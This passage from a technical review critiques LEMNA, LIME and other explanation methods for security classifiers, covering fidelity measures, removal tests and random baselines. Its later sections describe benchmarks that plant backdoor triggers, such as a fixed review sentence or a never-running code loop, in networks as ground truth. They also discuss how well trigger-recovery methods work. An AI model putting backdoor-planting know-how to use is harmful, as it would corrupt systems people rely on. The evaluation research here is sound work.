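The first objection is that LIME assumes the decision boundary, which separates inputs with different labels, is almost straight near the input. If the boundary is strongly curved there, many of LIME's altered copies of the input lie outside the small region where a straight line fits, and they distort the surrogate.

Guo and colleagues also object that LIME treats features as independent, although a recurrent network responds to combinations of neighbouring elements. Their example is a product review containing "not worth the price". The word "not" alone is a poor explanation of a negative label, since it also occurs in "not bad". A good explanation would select the whole phrase.

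### How LEMNA works

To keep neighbours together, LEMNA uses a constraint known as the fused lasso. For a linear regression with coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_M$, it limits the total difference between adjacent coefficients:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_j - \beta_{j-1}| \le S.$$

A small $S$ gives adjacent bytes nearly equal coefficients, so they tend to enter the explanation as a group. The usual fused lasso, as described in lecture notes by Breheny, a statistician at the University of Iowa, also penalises the sum of the $|\beta_j|$, which makes many coefficients exactly zero. LEMNA omits this penalty.

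For curved boundaries, LEMNA uses a mixture of $K$ linear regressions, called components. The model assumes that each output $y$ comes from one component, which chance selects with probability $\pi_k$, plus normally distributed noise:

$$y \sim \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, N(\beta_k x, \sigma_k^2).$$

Several straight lines can approximate a curve, as the sides of a polygon approximate a circle. The line that passes closest to the input serves as the explanation.

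Fitting the mixture involves a circular problem. The components are easy to fit if one knows which copies belong to which, and the copies are easy to assign once the components are known. Expectation maximisation starts from a guess and alternates between the two tasks:

1. As in LIME, blank out random features to make $N$ copies $x_i$, and record the classifier's outputs $y_i$.
2. Guess initial values for the coefficients, weights and variances.
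3. For each copy, compute the probability that component $k$ produced its output, $\hat z_{ik} = \pi_k N(y_i \mid \beta_k x_i, \sigma_k^2) \,/\, \sum_h \pi_h N(y_i \mid \beta_h x_i, \sigma_h^2)$.
4. Assign the copies accordingly, and fit each component to its own copies by least squares, subject to the limit $S$. Update $\pi_k$ to the component's share of the copies and $\sigma_k^2$ to its mean squared error.
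5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the components stop changing.
6. Pick the component that best approximates the classifier near the input, and report the features with the largest coefficients.

Guo and colleagues used $N = 500$ copies and $K = 6$ components for both classifiers. They set $S$ to 0.0001 for machine code and to 10,000 for PDFs, where the large value effectively switches the constraint off. Each explanation took about ten seconds. Their formulation of the fitting problem weights all copies equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original.

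### Four measures of fidelity

The first measure is the error of the surrogate. For each of $n$ test inputs, Guo and colleagues compared the classifier's probability $p_i$ with the surrogate's estimate $\hat p_i$ and computed the root mean square error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - \hat p_i)^2}.$$

| | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.118 |
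| LEMNA | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.026 |

LEMNA's error was about 8 to 17 times smaller on machine code and four and a half times smaller on PDFs.

The other three measures alter the input and record how often the classifier gives the result the original label:

- The deduction test is a removal test that blanks out the selected features. A low rate is good.
- The augmentation test copies the selected features into a random input from the opposite class. A high rate is good, because it means that the features carry the label with them.
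- The synthetic test keeps the selected features and gives all the others random values. Here too, a high rate is good.

With 25 selected bytes on the O0 programs, the rates were 5.79% in the deduction test, 93.94% in the augmentation test and 98.04% in the synthetic test. Blanking out only five bytes reduced the rate to 25% or less, and keeping only those five gave 85% to 90% in the synthetic test. LIME and a random baseline did much worse on all three tests, but when other researchers later retested the two methods, LIME did better than LEMNA. On PDFs, LIME was no better than random selection, which Guo and colleagues attribute to an uneven boundary caused by the many zeros in the data.

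The study's combination of tests is a strength. The deduction test measures whether the selected bytes are necessary for the label, and the synthetic test measures whether they are sufficient. Because the deduction test removes all the selected bytes together, it also accounts for redundant evidence among them, which occluding one feature at a time misses.

The comparison with LIME is less fair than it looks. Guo and colleagues gave both methods 500 copies "for a fair comparison", but LIME's text version uses 5,000 by default, and LIME had to estimate up to 200 coefficients from the 500. They also tried SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, but report only that it was very slow and did worse than LIME.

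Other settings gave nearly the same results. With 300 copies, four components or $S = 0.001$, the error on the O0 programs stayed between 0.0105 and 0.0118, and the deduction rate between 5.80% and 5.94%. No reported setting uses a single component, and none uses a large $S$ on machine code, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether LEMNA's lead comes from the mixture, the fused lasso or both.

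### Byte patterns and patches

Guo and colleagues also inspected explanations by eye and present fifteen from the function-start networks. In one, the network correctly marks the byte 55 (in hexadecimal notation) as a function start, and LEMNA highlights the bytes around it. In the O0 programs, 95% of functions begin with the sequence 55 89 e5, which saves an old memory address and sets up a new one. In another, the function starts with the byte 31, which often occurs in the middle of functions. LEMNA ranks the next two bytes, ed 5e, highest, and the three together open a standard function named `_start`.

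The mistakes also have readable explanations. One network wrongly reported a function start after the byte c3, a return instruction that usually comes at the end of a function. In this program, the compiler had placed one in the middle. These examples make the explanations plausible, and the O0 case is also reasonable evidence of fidelity, since a network could hardly be accurate without using such a common pattern. The rarer patterns are harder to judge. In two of the fifteen cases, the bytes given in the paper's discussion differ from those in its table.

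Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the classifiers. For each misclassified input, they replaced the five features that LEMNA identified as causing the error with random values. They added a few of these altered copies to the training data and retrained the network.

| | Missed, before | Missed, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
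| O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
| PDFs | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The gains are encouraging but are only weak evidence of fidelity. The errors came from the test set, as the code page *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models* confirms, so the networks were retrained on altered versions of the same inputs used to measure the improvement. Guo and colleagues also did not repeat the procedure with five randomly chosen features, which would have separated the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of extra training on difficult inputs.

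### A mixture that averages to a straight line

The weights $\pi_k$ in LEMNA's mixture are the same for every input. The surrogate's average prediction is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \sum_k \pi_k \beta_k x = \Bigl(\sum_k \pi_k \beta_k\Bigr) x,$$

which is a single linear function, however many components there are. Statisticians have a different model for curves, the mixture of experts, in which the weights change with the input. *Robust mixture of experts modeling using the t distribution* (2017) names this as one of the main differences between the two, and *Robust semi-parametric mixtures of linear experts using the contaminated Gaussian distribution* (2026) describes constant weights as a limitation of ordinary regression mixtures. Guo and colleagues cite an early paper on mixtures of experts, but the formula they give has constant weights.

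The separate components can still follow a curve if something determines which one applies where. During fitting, the classifier's output determines this, since step 3 assigns each copy to the component that comes closest to that output. However, a good fit does not determine a unique explanation. An example is XOR, the function that is 1 if exactly one of two features is on. Each pair of components below reproduces all four outputs exactly, provided that the better component handles each input, but each pair gives a different explanation of the input $(1,1)$.

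| Two components | The one that fits $(1,1)$ | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ and $z_1 + z_2$ | $0$ | 0, 0 |
| $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_2$ | $z_1 - z_2$ | 1, −1 |
| $2 - z_1 - z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2$ | $2 - z_1 - z_2$ | −1, −1 |

Switching off either feature raises the output from 0 to 1. Only the last explanation correctly predicts this, and it requires a constant term, which LEMNA's formula lacks. The example is artificial, but it illustrates a general problem with scoring the whole mixture and showing the user one component. The mixture can fit well because of components the user never sees.

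Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), from the same group, present a related method in *Explaining Deep Learning Models* that also assumes a single component is sufficient near the input. They concede that this assumption sometimes fails and suggest combining the coefficients of several components when it does.

Mixtures also have many parameters. Guo and colleagues count $K(2+M)$, which comes to 822 for PDFs and 1,212 for sequences of 200 bytes, and there are 500 copies to fit them to. The tight limit $S$ removes most of this freedom on machine code, but nothing does so on PDFs, so a low error there may partly reflect a surrogate flexible enough to fit almost any outputs.

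### Error at the explained input

The root mean square error in LEMNA's evaluation compares the surrogate with the classifier only at the explained inputs. A surrogate can have zero error at these inputs without explaining the predictions. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, give the example of a linear surrogate whose coefficients are all zero and whose constant term equals the classifier's output at the explained input.

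LEMNA's formula has no constant term, but equal coefficients have the same effect. Suppose the classifier's probability is 0.99 and the surrogate represents each of the 200 bytes by 1 if present and 0 if blank. A coefficient of 0.00495 for every byte reproduces the 0.99 exactly. This surrogate satisfies the fused lasso constraint for any $S$, even zero, and would score better than LEMNA did, but it ranks all bytes equally.

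The remedy that Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar propose is to test the surrogate $g_x$, fitted at $x$, on other inputs $x'$ drawn from a distribution $p_x$ around $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; x' \sim p_x}\bigl[(g_x(x') - f(x'))^2\bigr],$$

here with the squared error as the loss. In later work, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, call this neighbourhood-fidelity and the error at the input alone point-fidelity. LEMNA's advantage in the table of errors is an advantage in point-fidelity. It means that LEMNA's surrogate comes closer than LIME's to the classifier's output at $x$. LIME's surrogate generally misses that output, because it compromises among all the copies. Whether LEMNA's coefficients are more accurate is a separate matter, and the coefficients alone determine the ranking.

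*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that a surrogate can be accurate on average over a neighbourhood and still be wrong on the inputs its explanation is about, those that share the features it selects. LEMNA's synthetic test examines such inputs because it fixes the selected features and randomises the rest. This makes the test more informative than the RMSE, although it checks only the classifier's label and does not use the surrogate's coefficients.

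Researchers still often compare methods by surrogate error. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, uses RMSE to show that its method, HF-LIME, is more accurate than LIME on tabular data about diabetes and wine. Such figures are hard to interpret unless the reader knows which inputs the error was measured on.

### Nearly equal coefficients

The constraint $S = 0.0001$ is very tight. The difference between any two coefficients, however far apart their bytes, cannot exceed the sum of the differences between neighbours along the way:

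$$|\beta_i - \beta_j| \le \sum_{h=2}^{M} |\beta_h - \beta_{h-1}| \le 0.0001.$$

If the surrogate represents each byte as present or blank, blanking the most important byte changes its output by at most 0.0001 more than blanking the least important one. If it uses the byte's numerical value, from 0 to 255, the difference for two bytes of equal value is at most 0.0255. Either way, LEMNA's ranking of bytes depends on differences between coefficients that the method forces to be nearly equal.

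When $S$ is small, the constraint also favours rankings that put one block of adjacent bytes at the top over rankings that put several scattered bytes there. Raising a run of adjacent coefficients by $h$ above the rest uses $2h$ of the permitted total, $h$ at each end, however long the run is. Raising $m$ isolated coefficients by the same amount uses $2hm$. This preference suits function starts, where the informative bytes are close together, but it would suit a network that combines a word at the beginning of a text with another at the end much less well.

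Grouping is also different from modelling an interaction. In a surrogate such as $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2(x_2 + x_3)$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ share a coefficient, but each contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. If they stood for "not" and "bad", the surrogate could give both words the same positive weight, but it would then wrongly predict that "bad" alone makes a review more positive. The fused lasso helps LEMNA select whole phrases, but it does not represent the dependence between features that Guo and colleagues criticise LIME for ignoring.

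LEMNA's explanations can also be long. When Warnecke and colleagues re-implemented it with three components and $S = 0.001$, it marked large parts of a sequence as relevant, which they attribute to the fused lasso. For one malicious Android application, they scaled the attributions to between −1 and 1 and found 2,048 above 0.2 for LEMNA and 14 for LRP. A high count like LEMNA's is to be expected if all coefficients are nearly equal and positive, because dividing by the largest puts them all close to 1.

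Without the constraint, coefficients can differ widely, but their sizes then depend on the units of the features. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, applied LEMNA to a record of network traffic with $S = 10$. One feature had a coefficient of 1 but added nothing to the surrogate's output because its value in the record was 0. The start time, with a value of about 1.3 billion, added 0.06 despite a coefficient of only $4.5 \times 10^{-11}$. According to the survey, LEMNA would probably work better if one first sorted the values into a few categories.

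Guo and colleagues converted every PDF feature to 0 or 1, which removes the problem of units. But in their explanation of one malicious PDF, three of the five most important features have the value 0. If blanking a feature means setting it to zero, these features are the same in every copy, so the classifier's outputs contain no information about their effect.

### Blanked and transplanted bytes

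Machine code has no byte value that means "blank". On x86 processors, even two zero bytes in a row form an instruction, which adds one number to another. Instructions also vary in length, so changing a byte can alter where the next instruction begins. After 25 such changes, the 200 bytes may be unlike anything a compiler would produce. If the network then no longer reports a function start, the explanation may have identified the bytes the network relied on, or the network may never have been trained on such code.

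The random baseline controls for part of this problem, because it blanks out the same number of bytes. But it scatters them over the whole sequence, whereas LEMNA's constraint favours adjacent ones. A better control would select the 25 bytes closest to the supposed function start without using the network. This rule would probably do well on all three tests, because the bytes shown in the fifteen published examples never span more than about a dozen positions. Guo and colleagues did not include such a control, so their results don't establish how much LEMNA adds to the knowledge that nearby bytes matter.

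A large selection can hide further errors. If a network recognises a function by the three bytes 55 89 e5, a selection of these three and 22 irrelevant ones can pass every test. The results for five bytes are better evidence than the results for 25 because a smaller selection has room for fewer irrelevant bytes.

The augmentation and synthetic tests also place the selected bytes in contexts that real programs do not contain. The augmentation test inserts bytes from one program into another, which may split the instructions on either side, and the synthetic test surrounds the selected bytes with random values. A high rate in these tests means that the selected bytes can produce the label in such contexts, but a network that combines distant parts of a sequence may behave differently there than it does on real programs.

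LEMNA's first author has since worked on this problem as a co-author of *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025), which treats the proper evaluation of explanations as an open question. Its method combines fine-tuning with random masking. According to the project page, *Finetune Fidelity (F-Fidelity)*, the masking is meant to prevent the removal step from creating out-of-distribution inputs.

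## Re-tests of explanation methods on security classifiers

LEMNA outperformed LIME when its designers compared the two on their own classifiers. Two other groups later ran similar tests on a wider range of security classifiers. Warnecke and colleagues tested both methods and four others, and LIME beat LEMNA on every classifier. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did not include LEMNA. It examined the removal tests behind such comparisons and found that deleting random features can lower a classifier's score more than deleting the ones an explanation selects.

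### Six methods on four classifiers

Warnecke and colleagues tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA on four published classifiers, which they rebuilt:

- Drebin+ is a multilayer perceptron that detects malicious Android applications from thousands of features, such as the permissions an application requests.
- Mimicus+ is a multilayer perceptron that detects malicious PDF files. It follows the PDF classifier in the LEMNA study and has the same 135 features, each 0 or 1.
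- DAMD is a convolutional network that detects malicious Android applications from their bytecode, in sequences of up to 520,000 instructions.
- VulDeePecker is an LSTM that detects vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code. It processes snippets of 50 tokens (names, operators and punctuation marks), with placeholders such as VAR0 for the original variable names.

Their measure of fidelity, descriptive accuracy, is a removal test. For an input $x$ of class $c$, one removes the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest and records the classifier's remaining score for that class:

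$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f_c(x \text{ without its } k \text{ top-ranked features}).$$

A low value is good, despite the name, because removing the right features should make the score fall quickly. Warnecke and colleagues plotted the average score against $k$ and computed the area under the curve. An area near 0 means the score falls almost at once, and an area near 1 means the removals have little effect. To remove a feature, they replaced it with zero for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, an instruction that does nothing (a no-op) for DAMD, and an embedding of zeros for VulDeePecker.

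| | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient | LIME | LEMNA | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated gradients did best on three classifiers and came a very close second to LIME on VulDeePecker. Access to the network's weights does not guarantee a good result. The plain gradient is also a white-box method, but it did almost as badly as KernelSHAP on VulDeePecker. A derivative describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, whereas the test removes whole tokens.

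On DAMD, only the features picked by integrated gradients and LRP had much effect on the score. LIME's lead over LEMNA means little because both methods largely failed. Each estimated the effects of up to half a million instructions from 500 altered copies of the input.

Two methods can score similarly and still give different explanations. In one VulDeePecker snippet, the program reserves space for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it with the function `memmove`. LIME highlighted `memmove` and counted another function, `wmemset`, as evidence against a vulnerability, while integrated gradients highlighted `wmemset` as evidence for one. Over the whole data set, the two methods average 0.571 and 0.574, too close to justify preferring either explanation. A programmer will find LIME's more plausible, but that is not evidence that the network relied on `memmove`.

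Warnecke and colleagues also included no random baseline for the areas, so LEMNA's 0.764 on VulDeePecker might be much better than chance or no better at all.

### Sparsity and stability

An analyst can inspect only a few features, so Warnecke and colleagues also measured sparsity. They scaled each explanation's attributions to between −1 and 1 and computed the "mass around zero", which is the fraction of features whose scaled attribution lies within a distance $r$ of zero. They then took the area under this curve as $r$ goes from 0 to 1. It works out as

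$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |r_i|,$$

where the $r_i$ are the scaled attributions. A high area means that most attributions are close to zero.

On VulDeePecker, the area was 0.839 for integrated gradients, 0.745 for LIME and 0.416 for LEMNA. The mean absolute scaled attribution per token was therefore 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.58 for LEMNA. The Android application in which LEMNA marked 2,048 features and LRP marked 14 is an extreme example of LEMNA's tendency to spread attribution widely. Warnecke and colleagues point out that sparsity is not evidence of fidelity, since a method can give a high attribution to a few meaningless features and zero to the rest.

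LEMNA, LIME and KernelSHAP draw altered copies of the input at random, so two runs can give different explanations. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times and computed the share of the top features that two runs had in common, using the top 50 for DAMD and the top 10 for the other classifiers.

| | LIME | LEMNA | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 |
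| DAMD | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 |

The three white-box methods always score 1 because they perform a fixed calculation. On PDFs, LEMNA's two lists of ten features shared only about three. On DAMD, its two lists of 50 shared fewer than one on average. The VulDeePecker figures are less impressive than they look, because two random selections of ten tokens out of 50 would share two on average, an overlap of 0.2.

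Instability limits fidelity, but it does not necessarily mean that every run is wrong. If several tokens carry the same evidence, different runs may pick different ones. Drawing more altered copies would reduce the instability that comes from sampling, and LIME's usual text version draws ten times as many as were used in this comparison.

Black-box methods can also fail to produce an explanation. KernelSHAP returned only zeros for one harmless application. Removing features often makes a malicious program look harmless but rarely the reverse, so nearly all the altered copies of a harmless program keep the same label. Warnecke and colleagues require at least 5% of the copies to change class, and 66% of the Drebin+ samples and 7% of the VulDeePecker samples fail this requirement.

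### Whether LEMNA's settings explain the reversal

Warnecke and colleagues' version of LEMNA used three components instead of the original six and, for sequences, set the limit $S$ to 0.001 instead of 0.0001. Both versions used 500 altered copies.

These changes are unlikely to account for LEMNA's poor results. Guo and colleagues had tried $S = 0.001$ and, separately, four components on machine code, and neither made much difference. The larger $S$ also loosens the constraint, which should help LEMNA distinguish important tokens from their neighbours.

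The PDF classifier is the best comparison because it has the same 135 features in both studies and the constraint is effectively off in both, so only the number of components differs among these settings. A mixture of three components has 411 parameters and a mixture of six has 822, so the smaller one should be easier to estimate from 500 copies, although it can follow a curved boundary less closely. Yet LIME was no better than random selection in the original study and clearly better than LEMNA in the re-test. LIME itself may account for part of the change, because Warnecke and colleagues also wrote their own version of it, which measures distance by cosine similarity and uses a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero.

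Another possible cause is that LEMNA can give top ranks to features that are already zero, as it did for a malicious PDF in the original study. If the re-implemented version did the same, its descriptive accuracy would be worse, because setting such a feature to zero doesn't change the input.

For sequences, the task probably matters more than the settings. LEMNA favors blocks of adjacent features, which suits finding function starts, but a vulnerability may depend on the size of a buffer in one line and a copying instruction several lines later. LIME's coefficients were also easier to estimate than in the original study, because there were 50 of them rather than up to 200, estimated from 500 copies.

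The replacement value cannot explain why LIME beat LEMNA, since both methods switch features off in the same way, but it may have affected other comparisons. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the rankings of attribution methods in two standard removal tests are highly sensitive to the replacement value. Integrated gradients normally uses a baseline of zeros, which is also the replacement value for three of the four classifiers, while the plain gradient uses no baseline.

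### Random deletion

He and colleagues give an example from VulDeePecker in which the network scores a snippet as almost certainly vulnerable. Deleting the 20% of tokens that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered the score by 72.33 percentage points, and deleting the top 20% by integrated gradients lowered it by 72.39. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13.

This is only one snippet, and a random selection can include the decisive tokens by chance. The averages for images are better evidence. He and colleagues deleted the top 10% of pixels from images in the data sets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The table gives the average drop in probability for some of their ten methods.

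| Pixels deleted | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0% | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| By gradient | 20.8% | 53.1% | 68.5% |
| By integrated gradients | 58.1% | 51.4% | 67.3% |
| By occlusion | 75.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| By LIME | 62.3% | 27.2% | 43.0% |

On MNIST, the explanations are far better than chance. On CIFAR-10, random deletion beats all ten methods, and on Tiny ImageNet only the plain gradient beats it, by about one percentage point. He et al. call this "random dominance". They found it milder on text and security data, but still saw it on DAMD and VulDeePecker. They observe that random deletion affects malicious or vulnerable samples most, because removing parts of a malicious program tends to make it look harmless. Black-box methods struggle with harmless samples for the same reason.

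He et al. attribute random dominance to out-of-distribution inputs. To check this, they ran an out-of-distribution detector on CIFAR-10 images from their versions of the LEMNA study's three tests. They call these tests reduction (deletion), augmentation and synthesis. Their synthesis test places the selected pixels on a black background. The detector flagged 10.15% of the original images, 64.24% of the reduction images, 58.66% of the augmentation images and 99.99% of the synthesis images.

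The tests produce unusual images, but the share of images flagged as unusual does not correspond to how well the random baseline did against the explanation methods. The synthesis test had the highest share of flagged images, yet it was the only one of the three in which every method beat the random baseline on CIFAR-10. KernelSHAP raised the probability of the right class by 15.3% and LIME by 13.1%, compared with 0.2% for random pixels. LIME had the second-best result of the ten methods in the synthesis test but the worst in the reduction test.

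A simpler explanation for the pattern is the arrangement of the deleted pixels. Random deletion scatters about a hundred black dots over a CIFAR-10 image and disturbs every part of it. LIME selects whole patches of similar neighbouring pixels, so deleting them leaves the rest of the image intact. Occlusion also works with patches, and it also did worse than the gradient in the reduction test on CIFAR-10. When only the selected pixels remain, a coherent patch is more useful to the network than scattered dots. On MNIST, where the background is already black, most random deletions change nothing.

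A fairer baseline would delete random patches of the same size and shape as those in the explanation or, for code, random runs of tokens of the same length. The original tests of LEMNA had the opposite problem, a scattered random baseline that was too easy to beat.

### Three trend tests

He and colleagues propose three tests that do not remove features. Two of them rely on a backdoor, a planted association between a fixed pattern, the trigger, and a wrong label. The experimenters add the trigger to some training examples, give these the wrong label, and train the network until it assigns that label whenever the trigger is present, so the trigger serves as ground truth.

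- The evolving-model-with-backdoor test starts with a clean network and saves copies of it as it learns the backdoor. For each copy, one records the probability of the wrong label and the trigger coverage, which is the share of the trigger's features among the explanation's top features.
- The partial-trigger test uses the finished network and shows it 10% of the trigger, then 20%, and so on up to the whole. One again compares the probability of the wrong label with the trigger coverage.
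- The evolving-model test needs no backdoor. One saves copies of a network during ordinary training and compares how much the training error changes between copies with how much the explanation changes.

In the evolving-model test, the change in the explanation is

$$\Delta F_i = 1 - \frac{|F_i \cap F_{i-1}|}{|F|},$$

where $F_i$ is the set of top features for copy $i$ and $|F|$ is the size of each set. As training converges and the error settles, a good explanation should settle too.

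The score in each test is the Pearson correlation between the two sequences. It is 1 if they have an exact increasing linear relationship, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they have an exact decreasing one. He and colleagues average the three correlations to get an overall score.

For text, they trained an LSTM on IMDB film reviews and put the trigger "I have watched this movie last year." at the end of a review. For VulDeePecker, the trigger was a loop that never runs, so it does not affect the program's behavior. The backdoors worked on 100% of the reviews and 98.5% of the code snippets that contained a trigger.

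Integrated gradients had the highest average on both, at 0.82 for IMDB and 0.45 for VulDeePecker. SmoothGrad reached 0.75 on IMDB. The next best result on VulDeePecker was 0.30, for a variant that combines integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. He and colleagues recommend both integrated gradients and this variant, but even the best result on VulDeePecker is small by their scale, where a correlation above 0.3 is small and one above 0.5 is moderate.

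Black-box methods generally did worse than white-box methods on sequences. This conflicts with Warnecke and colleagues' result for VulDeePecker, where LIME narrowly had the best descriptive accuracy. Random sampling may explain part of the conflict. In their experiments, two LIME runs on the same snippet and network shared only 44.6% of their top tokens. With that much sampling noise, $\Delta F_i$ would stay around 0.55 even after the network had stopped changing, so LIME would do badly in the evolving-model test even if its average explanation was accurate.

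### What the correlations measure

A correlation does not measure the level of a sequence or the scale of its changes. Trigger coverage that rises from 1% to 5% in equal steps has the same correlation with the probability as coverage that rises from 20% to 100% in equal steps, even though an explanation with 5% coverage misses almost the whole trigger. A method can likewise pass the evolving-model test by converging on the wrong features.

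The sequences are also short. For VulDeePecker, He and colleagues chose five intermediate networks for each of the two tests that follow a network through training. Two unrelated sequences of five normally distributed numbers have a correlation of 0.45 or more about 22% of the time. Averaging over tests reduces this uncertainty, but results can differ widely between tests. In He and colleagues' illustrations, all from image networks, the plain gradient has a correlation of 0.979 in the evolving-model-with-backdoor test and −0.880 in the partial-trigger test.

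The choice of intermediate networks is also a problem, because He and colleagues discarded networks that departed from the expected trend and replaced them with neighbouring ones. For VulDeePecker, they kept only networks whose training error was lower than the previous network's. They say that such outliers were rare, and the filter applies equally to all methods. However, a sudden rise in the error is a useful test case, because a good explanation should change there too.

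He et al. also checked whether the trend tests identify the better method when the answer is known. They trained an image network on aeroplanes in front of coasts and cats in bedrooms. It classified backgrounds alone with 90.1% accuracy and objects alone with 58.5%, so it relied mainly on the background. The combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did better in the trend tests than integrated gradients alone, and its explanations also matched the background more closely, with a similarity score of 0.81 against 0.25. This supports the trend tests, but it is one comparison of two methods on one network, and a random choice would have had a 50% chance of being right.

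### Does the network rely on the whole trigger?

The two backdoor tests compare the explanation with the trigger the experimenters planted, but the network may have learned only part of that trigger. He and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier study that used a backdoor as ground truth. They assume only that the network learns "at least some of the backdoor features". Whether this is enough depends on the test.

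The partial-trigger test can rank explanations correctly even when the network ignores five of the seven trigger words. Suppose the words of the IMDB trigger appear one at a time, and the network responds only to the complete phrase "last year". The probability of the wrong label stays at 0 for six steps and jumps to 1 at the seventh. A faithful explanation highlights two of the seven words at the last step and none before, which gives a perfect correlation. An explanation that highlights every trigger word as it appears has a correlation of only 0.61.

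The evolving-model-with-backdoor test can give a misleading result for the same network. Halfway through training, the network might respond weakly to all seven trigger words and give the wrong label a probability of 0.5. By the end, it might respond only to "last year" and give that label a probability of 1. A faithful explanation's coverage would then fall from seven words to two as the probability rises, so the correlation would be negative. The test needs the stronger assumption that the network uses more of the trigger as it becomes more certain.

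He and colleagues support their assumption by pointing to methods that recover a trigger from a trained network, but other work suggests that the recovered pattern is often inaccurate. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the pattern does not always match the original trigger and can differ between runs. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) tested one recovery method, Neural Cleanse, on image networks. As the networks became deeper, the recovered patterns deviated further from the planted trigger and began to resemble images of the target class. This does not prove that deep networks ignore part of a trigger, because the recovery method may be at fault, but it removes much of the support for assuming that they learn the trigger as planted.

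The partial-trigger test offers more direct evidence because it records how the network responds to each portion of the trigger. In He and colleagues' image example, the probability of the wrong label rises as they show more of a white square, so that network responds to the amount of the trigger. This result does not necessarily hold for a sentence or a loop, where one token may be enough to cause the wrong label.

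The trigger for DAMD has a different weakness. It consists of 20 no-ops at the end of the program, and He and colleagues note that the value 0 stands for a no-op in this data set. If LIME and KernelSHAP switch an instruction off by setting it to 0, switching off part of the trigger does not change the program, so the two methods could not detect this trigger however well they worked. The poor results of black-box methods on DAMD may therefore be due to the choice of trigger.

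*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution for images. Its test takes an image that contains a trigger and replaces the pixels an explanation ranks highest with those of the clean original. If the network no longer gives the wrong label, the explanation included enough of the trigger to disable it, even if it left out parts that don't affect the network's output. Using pixels from the original image also avoids blank patches. However, the paper tests only white-box methods, and one of its other measures still scores an explanation by how much of the whole trigger it covers.

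### Later tests on security data

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on VulDeePecker and two similar detectors, this time with a random baseline. They altered the top-ranked tokens and measured the average drop in the predicted probability that the code is vulnerable. They used SARD, a database of test programs, and the Fan data set, which comes from real open-source projects. The table gives their results for VulDeePecker with seven tokens altered. DeepLift, which is related to LRP, compares the input with a reference input.

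| | Drop in probability, SARD | Drop in probability, Fan | Coverage of corrected lines, SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| DeepLift | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

All five methods beat random selection by a wide margin on both data sets, which is strong evidence that random dominance is not a general property of code classifiers. Cheng and colleagues used only vulnerable snippets that the detector had classified correctly, the samples He and colleagues found most sensitive to random deletion. The number of tokens deleted may explain why the two studies differ. In their example, He and colleagues delete a fifth of the snippet, or ten tokens if it has 50, which may be enough to change the prediction whichever tokens are chosen.

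To fix a vulnerability, a programmer has to change certain lines of code. The last column gives the share of the tokens on those lines that are among the seven selected. With seven tokens, the best possible average is 0.83. LIME has the largest drop in probability, but it reaches only 0.23 here, barely more than random selection. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone is not enough to judge an explanation. That is true for someone trying to repair the code, but low coverage of those tokens does not show that the explanations misrepresent the detector. They also found that the detectors respond to text features unrelated to vulnerabilities, and a faithful explanation should highlight those features.

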